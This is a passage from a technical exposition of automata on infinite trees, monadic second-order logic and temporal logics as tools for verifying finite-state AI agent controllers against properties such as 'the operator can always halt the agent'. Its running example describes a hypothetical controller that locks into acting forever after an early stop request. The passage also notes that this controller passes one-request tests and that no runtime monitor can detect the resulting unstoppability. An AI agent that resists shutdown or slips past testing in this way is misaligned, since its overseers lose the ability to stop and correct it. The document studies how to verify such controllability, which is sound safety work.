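# Automata on infinite trees for verifying finite-state AI agents, and their limits with neural policies

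## Agent controllers and the trees of their possible behaviour

An automaton on infinite trees is an abstract machine with finitely many states that works through an infinite tree from the root outwards and accepts or rejects it. Logicians and computer scientists use these automata to analyse systems that run indefinitely and respond to unpredictable inputs, such as circuits, communication protocols and the control programs of AI agents. One infinite tree can represent every possible future of such a system, with a branch for each sequence of inputs, so a question about what the system might do becomes a question about the tree. In *Decidability of Second-Order Theories and Automata on Infinite Trees* (1969), Michael Rabin proved that an algorithm can answer every question about the infinite binary tree expressible in monadic second-order logic, a formal language with variables for nodes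 and for sets of nodes. The theorem covers agents whose control program has a fixed, finite memory. Most current AI agents choose their actions with a trained neural network, and for many of them the method fails or becomes impractical.

### Finite-state controllers

The controller of an agent is the part that reads inputs, updates an internal state and chooses outputs. A finite-state controller has a fixed finite set of internal states and a fixed transition table. Its standard mathematical model is the Moore machine, which Edward F. Moore described in 1956. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2017), in *Symmetric Synthesis*, a paper on building distributed systems from identical components, write the machine as $(S, I, O, \delta, s_{init}, L)$, where

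- $S$ is a finite set of states, and $s_{init}$ is the one in which the machine starts;
- $I$ is the set of inputs and $O$ the set of outputs;
- $\delta$ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and input;
- $L$ is the labelling function, which gives each state its output.

The machine starts in $s_{init}$ and emits that state's label. Each time an input arrives, the machine looks up the next state in the table, moves there and emits the new label. This repeats forever. There is no final state, so the model represents an agent that has shut down as one that never leaves a state labelled "halt".

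Two small controllers, G and B, are the running example. Input 1 is a stop request from a human operator, and input 0 is no request. G has three states, s (starting), w (working) and h (halted). B has a fourth, l (locked), and responds differently from G to a stop request in state s.

| State | Output | G on input 0 | G on input 1 | B on input 0 | B on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | act | w | w | w | l |
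| w | act | w | h | w | h |
| h | halt | h | h | h | h |
| l | act | – | – | l | l |

G ignores a stop request at the first step, since s leads to w either way. Any later request halts it permanently. B also halts on a later request unless one came at the first step, in which case it moves to l and keeps acting whatever the operator sends. A tester who sends B only one request, at any step, will see exactly what G would have done. The shortest input sequence that separates the two controllers is a request at the first step followed by another at the second.

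Researchers in automated planning use the same object. They mostly work with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model an environment that changes partly by chance and whose true state the agent cannot see. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) defines the controller with the same parts as a Moore machine: a set of nodes, an action for each node, a table that gives the next node for each observation, and an initial node. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, but its table may lack entries for observations that the designer does not expect. To check such a controller against every possible input, one must first fill these gaps, for instance with transitions to an extra error state.

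In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) prefer a variant in which the action depends on the current observation as well as the internal state. This variant works like a Mealy machine and needs fewer states. For a deterministic controller, the choice mainly affects the number of states, because a Moore machine can imitate a Mealy machine by storing the latest input in its state. Doing so multiplies the number of states by at most the number of inputs and adds one for the start. The controllers of Hudák and colleagues also pick actions and memory updates at random, which is a more serious departure because the same input history can then produce different outputs.

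### From the table to the tree

The behaviour tree of a controller has one node for each finite input history. The root is the empty history $\varepsilon$, and the node 10 stands for "a stop request, then none". Each node carries the output that the controller gives after that history. In symbols, the label of a node is

$$\tau(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = L(\delta(\dots\delta(\delta(s_{init}, x_1), x_2)\dots, x_n)),$$

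which means: start in the start state, follow the table once for each input, and read off the output at the end. For the history 101, G goes from s to w, stays in w, and moves to h, so the label is "halt". B goes from s to l and stays there, so the label is "act". These are the first three levels of both trees, with the state of the controller in brackets after each label:

```
Tree of G

                      act (s)
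                   0 /       \ 1
             act (w)           act (w)
            0 /   \ 1         0 /   \ 1
        act (w)  halt (h)  act (w)  halt (h)


Tree of B

                      act (s)
                   0 /       \ 1
             act (w)           act (l)
            0 /   \ 1         0 /   \ 1
        act (w)  halt (h)  act (l)  act (l)
```

The states in brackets are only an aid; the tree contains just the outputs. On these three levels the outputs differ only at node 11, but the trees differ more further down. At depth ten each has 1,024 nodes. In G's tree only two of them are labelled "act", the history with no requests and the history with one request at the first step. In B's tree 513 are, because half of all histories begin with a request and end up in the locked state.

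An infinite path through the tree is the complete future that follows from one endless sequence of inputs. The tree is built without assumptions about the operator or the surroundings, so it also contains futures that will never occur, such as one in which an operator sends a stop request at every step for a century. If the designer has a finite model of the environment, they can run the controller together with it. Hudák and colleagues do this when they evaluate a controller. Each state of the combined system pairs one state of the environment with one state of the controller, so the combined system is also finite.

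Although the tree is infinite, it repeats itself. The subtree at a node $v$ is the tree whose root is $v$, and the label of a node $u$ in it is the label of $vu$ in the original tree. *Ambiguity Hierarchy of Regular Infinite Tree Languages* (Rabinovich and Tiferet, 2020) defines subtrees in this way and calls a tree regular if it has only finitely many different ones. Every finite-state controller produces a regular tree, because what the controller does after a history depends only on the state in which that history left it. Two histories that end in the same state therefore have identical subtrees, so the tree has at most as many different subtrees as the controller has states. *Unfoldings and coverings of weighted graphs* (2022) proves the same bound for finite directed graphs in general.

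G's tree has exactly three different subtrees. Below any node in state h, every label is "halt". Below any node in state w, the agent acts until the next request and then halts. The third is the whole tree, in which the first request has no effect. B's tree has four, and the additional one has "act" at every node.

A regular tree can also be turned back into a finite-state controller, so the two describe the same behaviour. Ehlers and Finkbeiner do this as part of a longer proof, by grouping together all nodes with identical subtrees and making each group a state. On input $x$, the machine moves from the group of a node $t$ to the group of $tx$. It doesn't matter which node in the group is chosen as $t$, because nodes with identical subtrees also have identical subtrees after each input. For G's tree, this construction gives back the three states in the table.

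Many simple programs fall outside this class. One example is a controller that outputs "halt" whenever the stop requests so far outnumber the steps without one. After $n$ quiet steps, the operator needs $n+1$ requests in a row to stop it. The subtrees at 0, 00, 000 and so on are therefore all different, and no finite table can produce them. Like every deterministic controller, this one still has a behaviour tree. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* notes that a state controller can represent any policy if it may have infinitely many states. One way to see this is to use the tree itself as the machine, with one state per history.

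Both example controllers have two inputs, so their trees are binary, as Rabin's theorem requires. Most real controllers have more than two inputs. Rabin showed how to encode a tree with more branches, even infinitely many at each node, in the binary tree. The step to a node's $i$-th child becomes a block of $i$ ones followed by a zero. For example, if the operator could send nothing, "pause" or "stop", the three inputs would become 10, 110 and 1110, and the history "nothing, then stop" would become the node 101110. Nodes in the middle of a block, such as 1 and 11, correspond to no real history, so any property of the coded tree has to skip them.

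The controller must also change to match the code. With $k$ inputs, each state gets $k$ helper states that count the ones in an unfinished block, and strings that are not valid codes lead to one shared dead state. A controller with $n$ states therefore becomes one with $n(k+1)+1$ states, so a four-state controller with three inputs becomes one with 17. A fixed-length code also works and is shorter when there are many inputs. With either code, the controller remains finite and its tree remains regular.

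### Neural policies

A neural policy is a controller whose choices come from a trained neural network. Three kinds matter for verification, and they differ in what they retain between steps. A feed-forward network retains nothing and computes its output from the current input alone. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it with every input. A language-model agent with a growing context adds its inputs, reasoning and actions to a transcript and computes each new action from that transcript.

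The recurrent network is the neural policy most similar to a finite-state controller. Hudák and colleagues describe both as state machines, except that the network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers and so has infinitely many possible values. In their setting, this means they cannot in general calculate exactly how well a recurrent policy performs and have to estimate it from simulations. They therefore extract a finite-state controller that mimics the network and calculate that controller's performance instead.

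In a language-model agent, the memory is text. *Lean4Agent* (2026) defines such an agent as a model that can run a loop alternating internal reasoning with actions. *MORTIS* (2026), which is about managing the model's working memory during such loops, lists append-only context as one type of model input. In this type, the earlier text remains a prefix of the new text, so different histories generally leave different transcripts, much as in the controller that counted requests.

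Some of these systems still use finite-state machines. *UFO3* (2025), a framework that spreads tasks over agents on several devices, gives its command-line agent three states: CONTINUE, FAIL and FINISH. *MarkovSim* (2026) runs computational simulations with an agent that moves from GENERATION to VERIFICATION, goes to REFINEMENT if a check fails, and can pause in ASK_HUMAN until an engineer replies. These states describe only part of the controller, because a language model decides what to do within each state. In UFO3, the model may also pick the next state, and the agent stores its commands and their results in a memory that it uses for later decisions.

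One can still treat such a frame as a finite-state controller by counting the model's choice of the next state as an additional input. The resulting tree contains every sequence of choices the model could make, including many that it never would. If no branch contains a forbidden output, the real agent never produces one, as long as its software follows the diagram. Claims that some branch exists do not carry over to the real agent in this way. For example, a branch that ends in "halt" does not show that the operator can stop the agent, because the branch may depend on the model choosing to halt.

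### Decidable and undecidable questions

For each controller and property, we can ask whether the controller has the property, which gives an infinite family of yes-or-no questions. A family is decidable if a single algorithm, given any question in it, always halts with the right answer, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. The classic undecidable family is the halting problem, where the question is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1937.

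An undecidable problem can still have easy cases. For many individual programs, for example, it is obvious whether they stop. A decidable problem can always be answered in finite time, but that may be far longer than anyone can wait. Closely related problems can also differ in decidability. Hudák and colleagues point out that searching for the best finite-state controller in a POMDP leads to questions that are undecidable in general, yet a standard tool can calculate a given controller's performance in a finite POMDP.

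For agents, the question is whether an algorithm can always correctly decide if a given controller's behaviour tree has a given property. Exploring the tree node by node is not enough. For example, the operator can no longer stop B once it reaches node 1, so B fails the property that the operator can still stop it after every possible history. But a search below node 1 finds only "act", and however deep it goes, it cannot rule out a "halt" further down. The transition table rules this out immediately, because l leads only to l.

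Finite-state controllers always allow a finite check of this kind, at least for properties in Rabin's logic. Rabinovich and Tiferet attribute to Rabin the result that a tree is regular exactly when a formula of monadic second-order logic can define its labels. A question about a finite-state controller's tree can therefore be written as a sentence of this logic, which Rabin's algorithm can decide. For controllers with unbounded memory, including some idealised recurrent networks, no algorithm answers the question in every case.

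## Stating safety properties of a branching future

An algorithm can check a controller only if the desired property is written in a language with an exact meaning. For example, "no reachable node is bad" means that no forbidden output, such as deleting the operator's files, occurs anywhere in the behaviour tree. "Below every node there is a halt node" means that, whatever has happened so far, some further sequence of inputs would halt the agent. Controllers G and B both have the first property, but only G has the second, because B can never halt once it has passed node 1.

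### Monadic second-order logic on the binary tree

Formulas of monadic second-order logic (MSO) use small letters for nodes and capital letters for sets of nodes. On the binary tree they consist of

- $x = y$, and $x \in X$ for "node $x$ belongs to set $X$";
- $x0$ and $x1$ for the two children, or successors, of node $x$;
- the connectives $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\to$ (if–then);
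- the quantifiers $\exists$ (there is) and $\forall$ (for all), which apply to nodes and also to sets.

Quantifying over sets of nodes makes the logic second-order. It is monadic because it has no quantifiers over relations between nodes. Adding such quantifiers would make it undecidable.

The labels enter as sets too. If $Bad$ is the set of nodes with a forbidden output, then "no reachable node is bad" becomes

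$$\forall x\, \neg (x \in Bad).$$

The halt property needs the phrase "$y$ lies below $x$", which is not among the building blocks. A set quantifier supplies it. Call a set closed if it contains both children of each of its members. The nodes below $x$, counting $x$ itself, form the smallest closed set that contains $x$. So $y$ lies below $x$ exactly when $y$ belongs to every closed set that contains $x$. With $H$ for the set of halt nodes, the whole formula is

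$$\forall x\, \exists y\, \Big( y \in H \wedge \forall X \big( (x \in X \wedge \forall z\, (z \in X \to (z0 \in X \wedge z1 \in X))) \to y \in X \big) \Big).$$

For B, the formula fails at $x = 1$. The set $X$ of all histories that begin with a stop request is closed and contains node 1 but no halt node, so no suitable $y$ exists.

Logicians often work with an even smaller language, which leaves fewer cases to handle when translating formulas into automata. Walukiewicz's *Monadic second-order logic on tree-like structures* drops the node variables and uses sets with a single member instead. MSO can express that a set has a single member by stating that it is not empty and that its only subsets are itself and the empty set.

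S2S, short for "second-order theory of two successors", is the collection of all true MSO sentences about the infinite binary tree. Such a sentence may not refer to an outside set like $H$, so it must describe the controller itself. For a finite-state controller, one introduces a set of nodes for each state and copies out the transition table. For G, the table becomes

$$\varepsilon \in S \;\wedge\; \forall z \left[\begin{array}{l} (z \in S \to (z0 \in W \wedge z1 \in W)) \;\wedge \\ (z \in W \to (z0 \in W \wedge z1 \in H)) \;\wedge \\ (z \in H \to (z0 \in H \wedge z1 \in H)) \end{array}\right].$$

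Only one division of the nodes among $S$, $W$ and $H$ satisfies this formula. If we require each node to be in exactly one set, add the halt property and put $\exists S\, \exists W\, \exists H$ in front, we get a sentence of S2S that is true exactly when G has the property. Deciding whether it is true is model checking, which means checking whether a given system satisfies a formula. Without the table, the sentence is true exactly when some tree has the property, so deciding it is a satisfiability problem. An algorithm that decides S2S solves both problems.

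MSO can also express stricter requirements on the same controllers. The formula $\forall x\,(x1 \in H)$ means that every stop request halts the agent at once. G violates this requirement because it ignores a request at the first step. The halt property is weaker, since even a controller that halts only after a thousand requests in a row satisfies it.

### Temporal logics

Engineers seldom write MSO by hand. They use temporal logics, which have no node variables and describe the future as seen from the current node. Clarke and Emerson introduced computation tree logic (CTL) in 1981. Its formulas combine labels and connectives with pairs of letters. The first letter of a pair is A, for "on every path from here", or E, for "on some path from here". The second is X for the next node, F for some node now or later, G for every node from now on, or U for "until". (This G stands for "globally" and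 is unrelated to controller G.)

In his lecture slides, Katoen (2007), in *CTL, LTL and CTL∗*, builds all of these from X and U. EF $\varphi$ abbreviates E(true U $\varphi$), and AG $\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg$EF$\,\neg\varphi$. The two example properties become

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\neg bad \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\; halt.$$

EF halt is true at a node if that node or some node below it is labeled "halt", and AG EF halt is true at the root if EF halt is true at every node in the tree.

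The quantifier E ranges over every possible input, whoever sends it. In the running example the operator sends all the inputs, so "some path leads to halt" and "the operator can halt the agent" are equivalent. If some inputs came from the surroundings, EF halt could be true only because the surroundings might send the right ones. We would then need to require that the operator has a strategy that reaches halt whatever the surroundings do. MSO can express this, because the histories that a strategy allows form a set of nodes.

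CTL cannot express some properties of paths, such as that the controller eventually halts for good on every path. For example, a controller might output "halt" while it waits, act for one step on the first request, and then halt for good. It eventually halts permanently on every path, including the path without requests, where it never acts. But the obvious CTL formula for this property, AF AG halt, is false for this controller. At every node on the path without requests, a request could still arrive and make the controller act, so no node on that path satisfies AG halt. Katoen outlines a proof that no other CTL formula expresses this property either.

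Emerson and Halpern removed this restriction in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986), which defined the logic CTL\*. It allows any combination of temporal operators after a single A or E, such as A(FG halt). CTL\* also contains linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe one path at a time and hold for a system if they hold on all its paths. Neither LTL nor CTL contains the other. According to Kfoury's *Model-Checking* (2018), LTL cannot express possibility and CTL cannot express fairness.

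A fairness condition excludes unrealistic paths, such as one on which the operator never sends a request. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) leaves CTL's formulas unchanged but restricts A and E to fair paths. If fair paths are those with infinitely many stop requests, G satisfies AF halt, but B does not, because B acts forever if the operator sends a request at every step.

The modal mu-calculus, which Dexter Kozen introduced in its present form in 1983, replaces the temporal operators with two simpler ones and a means of repetition. $\Diamond\varphi$ means that some child satisfies $\varphi$, and $\Box\varphi$ that every child does. The operator $\mu X$ picks out the smallest set of nodes that solves an equation for $X$, and $\nu X$ the largest. A node satisfies EF halt if it is a halt node or has a child that satisfies EF halt, so

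$$\mathsf{EF}\;halt = \mu X.(halt \vee \Diamond X), \qquad \mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\;halt = \nu Y.(\mathsf{EF}\;halt \wedge \Box Y).$$

For a finite-state controller, we can compute these sets on its states, because nodes in the same state have identical subtrees. The computation for $\mu$ starts with no states and adds those that the equation requires. State h enters in round one, w in round two because it leads to h, and s in round three because it leads to w. In B, state l never enters. The computation for $\nu$ starts with all states and removes those that violate the equation. It removes none from G. From B, it removes l first and then s, because s can lead to l. B fails because s is its start state.

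In order of expressive power, each logic below can express everything that the one above it can:

| Logic | What it adds | A property that the logic above cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | pairs such as AG and EF | – |
| CTL\* | free combinations of operators on a path | on every path, the agent eventually halts for good |
| Mu-calculus | smallest and largest solutions of equations | the agent acts at every even-numbered step |
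| MSO | quantifiers over sets | the current state lies on a cycle |

The even-step property requires $act$ to hold at every even step of every path and allows anything at the odd steps. In the mu-calculus it is $\nu X.(act \wedge \Box\Box X)$. Pierre Wolper showed in the early 1980s that LTL cannot express this property. CTL\* cannot express it either, because on a tree whose paths all carry the same labels, CTL\* can express no more than LTL.

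Translating the mu-calculus into MSO uses the same idea as the formula for "lies below". The smallest solution of an equation is the intersection of all sets that satisfy a certain closure condition, and a set quantifier can express this intersection. *Expressive completeness* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on the mu-calculus, gives a complete translation.

### The Janin–Walukiewicz theorem

The cycle property in the table's last row does not concern behaviour. If we split G's state w into two states that alternate and respond alike, no operator could notice, but w would no longer have a transition to itself. Bisimulation is the standard definition of "behaves alike" for such cases. *Invariance and Expressiveness* (Otto, 2026), a survey chapter on modal logic, explains it as a game. Two players share two markers, one in each of the two systems being compared. In each round, the challenger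 moves one marker along a transition, and the defender must move the other along a transition to a state with the same label. The systems are bisimilar if the defender can do this forever.

G and B are not bisimilar, even if the players ignore the inputs. The challenger moves B's marker from s to l, and the defender can only answer by moving G's marker to w. The challenger then moves G's marker from w to h. B cannot reach a halt state from l, so the defender loses in the second round. The same difference makes the CTL formula EX AX act true of B, which can move to a state where every next output is "act", and false of G.

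Janin and Walukiewicz proved in *On the Expressive Completeness of the Propositional mu-Calculus* (1996) that the mu-calculus can express exactly those MSO properties that never distinguish between bisimilar systems. Any MSO property that the mu-calculus cannot express therefore depends on details of how a system is represented that do not affect its behavior.

The proof in *Expressive completeness* first turns an MSO formula into a tree automaton, whose rules can require a node to have, for example, two different children of a certain kind. The proof then drops the requirement that the children be different. In general this changes the meaning, but not for a property that bisimilar systems either all have or all lack, because one can copy a child as often as necessary without changing the system's behaviour.

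Similar theorems hold for weaker logics. The oldest, which Otto describes, is that the modal operators without $\mu$ and $\nu$ express exactly the bisimulation-invariant properties of first-order logic, which has no set quantifiers. Colcombet, Doumane and Kuperberg mention another in *Tree Algebras and Bisimulation-Invariant MSO on Finite Graphs*, for a logic whose quantifiers range only over paths. The matching temporal logic is CTL\*.

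A formula might treat all bisimilar finite systems alike and still distinguish some bisimilar infinite ones. The 1996 theorem does not cover such a formula, and its proof does not carry over because it unfolds systems into infinite trees. Colcombet and colleagues proved that the mu-calculus can also express the properties such formulas define over finite systems, settling a question that had been open for almost three decades. The answer was already known for the behaviour trees of finite-state controllers, since *Bisimulation Invariant Monadic-Second Order Logic in the Finite* (2019) lists the regular trees among the classes for which the theorem holds.

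If the modal operators can name the input, as in "the child on input 1 satisfies $\varphi$", two binary behaviour trees are bisimilar only if they are identical, and the mu-calculus can express every MSO property of such trees. MSO is still more convenient for some properties, and Rabin proved his theorem for MSO.

### Why AG EF halt needs branching time

In an everyday version of the halt property from the newsletter Computer Things, it should always be possible to turn off a phone, even if its owner never does. LTL cannot express this, and not only because of the operators it uses.

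A linear-time property is a condition on single traces, where a trace is the sequence of outputs along one infinite path. A controller has the property if all its traces meet the condition. AG $\neg$bad is linear-time, since it only requires that no trace contains a bad output. AG EF halt is not linear-time, because the two example controllers, G and B, have the same traces but only G satisfies it. Systems with the same traces have the same linear-time properties, a textbook result quoted in Farzan's course slides, *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (2020). G's traces are "act" forever, and "act" at least twice followed by "halt" forever. B produces all of these through state w, and state l adds only "act" forever, which is already among them.

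Katoen's proof starts from the related observation that deleting transitions from a system can remove traces but never adds any, so the system keeps all its linear-time properties. But it may no longer satisfy AG EF halt if one of the deleted transitions was the only way to halt.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF halt. Katoen cites a theorem by Clarke and Draghicescu that a CTL formula either has no LTL equivalent or is equivalent to the formula left after deleting every A and E. For AG EF halt, that formula is GF halt, "at every point, the agent halts now or later". Randour points out in *Computation tree logic* that such a formula is too strong, because it requires the event to happen and not just to remain possible. G violates GF halt when no request ever comes.

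One could object that these traces leave out the inputs. If each trace also records them, G and B no longer have the same traces, since two requests at the start separate them. The full set of traces then even determines the tree. But a linear-time property still examines the traces one at a time, and a different argument shows that this is not enough:

1. Suppose some condition $P$ on single traces did define AG EF halt, so that a controller has the property exactly when all its traces meet $P$.
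2. Let A be a controller that always acts. Pick any infinite input sequence $\alpha$, and consider A's trace on it: the inputs $\alpha$ with the output "act" at every step.
3. Build another controller, $C_\alpha$, that acts as long as the inputs agree with $\alpha$ and halts for good at the first departure. It satisfies AG EF halt, because at every point a single input that departs from $\alpha$ would halt it.
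4. All traces of $C_\alpha$ therefore meet $P$. One of them is its trace on $\alpha$ itself, which is the same as A's trace on $\alpha$.
5. Since $\alpha$ was arbitrary, every trace of A meets $P$. By the assumption, A would satisfy AG EF halt, although it never halts.

So no condition on single traces defines the property for controllers in general. If only finite-state controllers count, the argument can use only sequences $\alpha$ that eventually repeat, because otherwise $C_\alpha$ has no finite table. These sequences are enough to rule out LTL and every other condition that a finite automaton on sequences can check, because if such a condition fails on any trace of A, it also fails on one whose inputs eventually repeat.

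For finite-state controllers, AG EF halt is equivalent to a more complicated condition: "if the inputs contain every finite block of 0s and 1s, the agent outputs 'halt' infinitely often". If a finite-state controller satisfies AG EF halt, there is a single block of inputs that takes it through a halt state from any starting state. If it fails the property, some input sequence leads into a part of the tree without halts and then runs through every block there. Random coin flips contain every block with probability one, so an operator who sends requests at random will almost surely halt a finite-state controller with the property, though perhaps only after a very long time. This guarantee does not hold for controllers with unbounded memory. If $\alpha$ contains every block, $C_\alpha$ acts forever on it despite satisfying AG EF halt.

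### Safety and liveness for trees

Leslie Lamport divided the requirements on programs into safety properties ("nothing bad ever happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined both precisely for single traces in 1985. If a trace violates a safety property, it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite prefix can be continued into a trace that satisfies it.

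Manolios and Trefler (2001), in *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time*, extended the distinction to trees. A tree can have a beginning in two senses. A finite-depth prefix stops every path by some fixed depth. A non-total prefix stops at least one path but may leave others infinite. One extends a prefix only at the points where it stops. This gives four kinds of property:

| Kind | Definition |
|---|---|
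| Universally safe | Every violating tree has a finite-depth prefix that no extension can repair |
| Existentially safe | Every violating tree has a non-total prefix that no extension can repair |
| Universally live | Every finite-depth prefix has an extension that satisfies the property |
| Existentially live | Every non-total prefix has an extension that satisfies the property |

AG $\neg$bad is universally safe. If a tree violates it, some node at a depth $d$ is bad. Truncating the tree just below depth $d$ keeps that node, so every extension of the truncated tree also violates the property.

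AG EF halt is universally live because any finite-depth prefix, even one with "act" at every node, can be extended by putting "halt" on all the nodes that follow, which gives every node a halt node below it. The ability to stop an agent is therefore formally a liveness property, although most people would call it a safety requirement because it protects them from harm. In a specification that demands both example properties, AG $\neg$bad is the safety part and AG EF halt is the liveness part. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) proves that every property of trees is the conjunction of a universally safe property and a universally live one.

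On binary trees, AG EF halt is also existentially safe. A tree that violates it has a node with no halt below, which in B's tree is node 1. If we keep the whole infinite subtree at node 1 and cut the tree off at node 0, the agent still cannot halt after node 1, whatever we attach at node 0. The evidence against B is a complete infinite subtree, so no finite test can show it.

The classification affects how one can enforce and prove a property. Manolios and Trefler cite an argument by Schneider that the security policies a monitor can enforce at run time correspond to safety properties. A monitor can block a forbidden output just before it happens, but if it observes only inputs and outputs, it cannot detect when an agent has become impossible to stop. Manolios and Trefler also note that proving safety usually needs only an induction over the transitions, while proving liveness often needs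 a measure of progress. For G, this measure is the number of steps to the nearest halt: 0 for h, 1 for w and 2 for s. Every state of G except h has a transition to a state with a smaller number, but B's state l cannot be assigned a number.

Adding a deadline turns the halt property into a safety property. "Below every node there is a halt node within $k$ steps" is universally safe, because a violation at depth $d$ is visible by depth $d+k$. The deadline version is often the better requirement, since an operator gains little from a stop procedure that may take a million steps. For a controller with at most $n$ states, AG EF halt is equivalent to this version with $k = n-1$, because the shortest route to a halt state never visits a state twice. A tester who knows that B has at most four states therefore needs to search only three levels below node 1 to conclude that B will never halt from there.

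## Rabin's theorem: turning a formula into a tree automaton

Limiting the search depth is a shortcut specific to the property AG EF halt. Rabin's method handles every MSO formula by translating it into a tree automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the trees for which the formula is true. This reduces a question about infinitely many nodes to one about a finite table.

*Trees, Automata, and Games* (Gurevich and Harrington, 1982) traces the method to J. Richard Büchi, who in 1962 translated every MSO formula about the natural numbers into an automaton that reads an infinite sequence. Negation was the hard case, and Büchi handled it with Ramsey's theorem. In 1966 Robert McNaughton instead converted Büchi's automata into deterministic ones, which have a single run on each sequence, so negating a formula only requires swapping acceptance and rejection.

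Büchi also asked whether the logic stays decidable when each element has two successors instead of one, which turns the number line into the binary tree. Rabin proved that it does, and his result settled several other problems, including Andrzej Grzegorczyk's question of whether an algorithm can decide the first-order theory of the closed sets of real numbers.

### Automata that run on trees

A tree automaton has a finite set of states, a start state and a list of transitions. Its states are separate from the controller's, and it reads only the labels of the behaviour tree. A transition $(q, a, q_0, q_1)$ applies when the automaton is in state $q$ at a node labelled $a$. It puts the automaton in state $q_0$ at child 0 and in state $q_1$ at child 1, and the automaton then processes the two subtrees separately.

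The automaton may be nondeterministic, so several transitions, or none, can apply to the same state and label. A run assigns the start state to the root of the tree, then assigns states to each node's children using a transition that applies at that node. The automaton accepts the tree if at least one run meets the acceptance condition on every path.

Since a path never ends, an acceptance condition cannot refer to a last state. It refers instead to the states that occur infinitely often on the path. Four versions are common:

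| Condition | What the designer specifies | When a path meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | a set $F$ of states | some state in $F$ occurs infinitely often |
| Parity | a number for each state | the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even |
| Rabin | pairs of sets $(L_1, U_1), \dots, (L_k, U_k)$ | for some $i$, states in $L_i$ occur only finitely often and some state in $U_i$ occurs infinitely often |
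| Muller | a list of sets of states | the set of all states that occur infinitely often is on the list |

Some authors use the largest number in the parity condition instead of the smallest. Rabin's 1969 definition of a tree automaton uses Muller's condition. The pairs now named after him appear later in the paper, in his proof for negation and his test of whether an automaton accepts any tree. *Snakes Can Be Fooled into Thinking They Live in a Tree* (Bartholdi and Salo, 2024), a paper on tiling problems, gives the modern definition and calls the two sets in a pair negative and positive.

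Parity, Rabin and Muller tree automata recognise the same properties, though they may need different numbers of states. Büchi tree automata are strictly weaker. A Rabin automaton with two states, "acted" and "halted", can check that the agent eventually halts for good on every path, written A(FG halt) in CTL\*. It records the previous label on each path, and its one Rabin pair is ({acted}, {halted}).

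No Büchi tree automaton recognises this property. Suppose one with $n$ states did. Label a node "act" if it ends in 0 and contains at most $n$ zeros, and every other node "halt". No path has more than $n$ "act" nodes, so the automaton accepts this tree. Take an accepting run and follow input 1 from the root until a state in $F$ appears. Then take one step on input 0, which leads to an "act" node, and follow input 1 again until the next state in $F$.

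After $n$ such rounds, the path has visited $F$ at least $n+1$ times, with an "act" node in each round. Two of these visits must be in the same state. We can therefore repeat the part of the tree between them forever, and the run will still be accepting, because the repeated path keeps visiting $F$ and every other path eventually continues as some path in the original run did. But the new tree has a path with infinitely many "act" nodes, so the automaton accepts a tree it should reject.

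A Büchi tree automaton can easily recognise the opposite property, that some path has infinitely many "act" nodes, because it only has to check one path. So Büchi tree automata may recognise a property but not its negation. MSO allows any formula to be negated, so Rabin needed a stronger acceptance condition.

### A two-state automaton for the halt property

The halt property needs only two states, c (clear) and p (promise pending). The start state is c, and these are the transitions:

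| State | On "act" | On "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| c | (p, c) or (c, p) | (c, c) |
| p | (p, c) or (c, p) | (c, c) |

The only Rabin pair is $(\emptyset, \{c\})$. Since its first set is empty, a path meets the condition if c occurs on it infinitely often. This automaton is therefore also a Büchi automaton. As a parity automaton, it would give c the number 0 and p the number 1.

State p at a node means that a "halt" node must occur at that node or below it. At an "act" node, the automaton always assigns p to exactly one child. A "halt" node meets the requirement, so both of its children start clear. The two states have the same transitions and differ only in the acceptance condition, which rules out any path on which the requirement stays pending forever.

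On G's tree, one accepting run begins as follows, with the automaton's state after each label:

```
                      act  c
                   0 /      \ 1
              act  p          act  c
            0 /   \ 1       0 /   \ 1
        act  c  halt  p   act  c  halt  p
```

At the root, both children are one step away from a halt node, so the promise can go to either. At nodes 0 and 1, the promise goes to the child on input 1, where G halts. Every node below a halt node is in state c.

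To prove the automaton correct, suppose first that it accepts a tree, and take an accepting run and any node $x$. If $x$ has the label "halt", there is nothing to show. Otherwise one child of $x$ is in state p. Move to that child, and as long as the label is "act", keep moving to the child in state p. If we never reached a halt node, the path would stay in p forever, which the acceptance condition forbids. So $x$ has a halt node below it, and the tree has the property.

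Now suppose that a tree has the property. Let $d(x)$ be the number of steps from $x$ to the nearest halt node at or below it, which is finite for every node. At an "act" node, $d(x)$ is at least 1 and some child has distance $d(x) - 1$. The run sends p to such a child, choosing child 0 if both qualify, and sends c to the other. While a path stays in p, the distance falls by one at each step until the path reaches a halt node, after which the next state is c. So c occurs infinitely often on every path, and the run is accepting.

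Some runs on G's tree fail. If p went to the child on input 0 at every "act" node, for example, the path without requests would stay in p forever. The automaton still accepts the tree because it needs only one successful run. No run on B's tree succeeds, because every node at or below node 1 has the label "act", so from node 1 the promise passes from parent to child forever, whichever children receive it.

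No deterministic tree automaton recognises AG EF halt, whatever its size or acceptance condition. In a deterministic automaton, the states along a path depend only on the inputs and outputs on that path. It therefore checks a condition on single traces, and by the earlier argument with the controllers $C_\alpha$, no such condition defines AG EF halt. The nondeterministic automaton can recognise AG EF halt because it can choose where to send p based on what is further down the tree.

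### From formulas to automata

Rabin encodes sets of nodes in the labels so that automata can be applied to formulas. If a formula mentions $n$ sets, each node gets a label of $n$ bits, and bit $i$ is 1 if the node belongs to the $i$-th set. For the halt property, a single bit can mark which nodes are in $H$. As in Walukiewicz's version of the logic, a set with one member can replace a node variable.

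Rabin first brings the formula into a normal form. A footnote in his paper credits M. Megidor with a more direct route, which builds an automaton for each part of the formula, from the smallest parts upwards:

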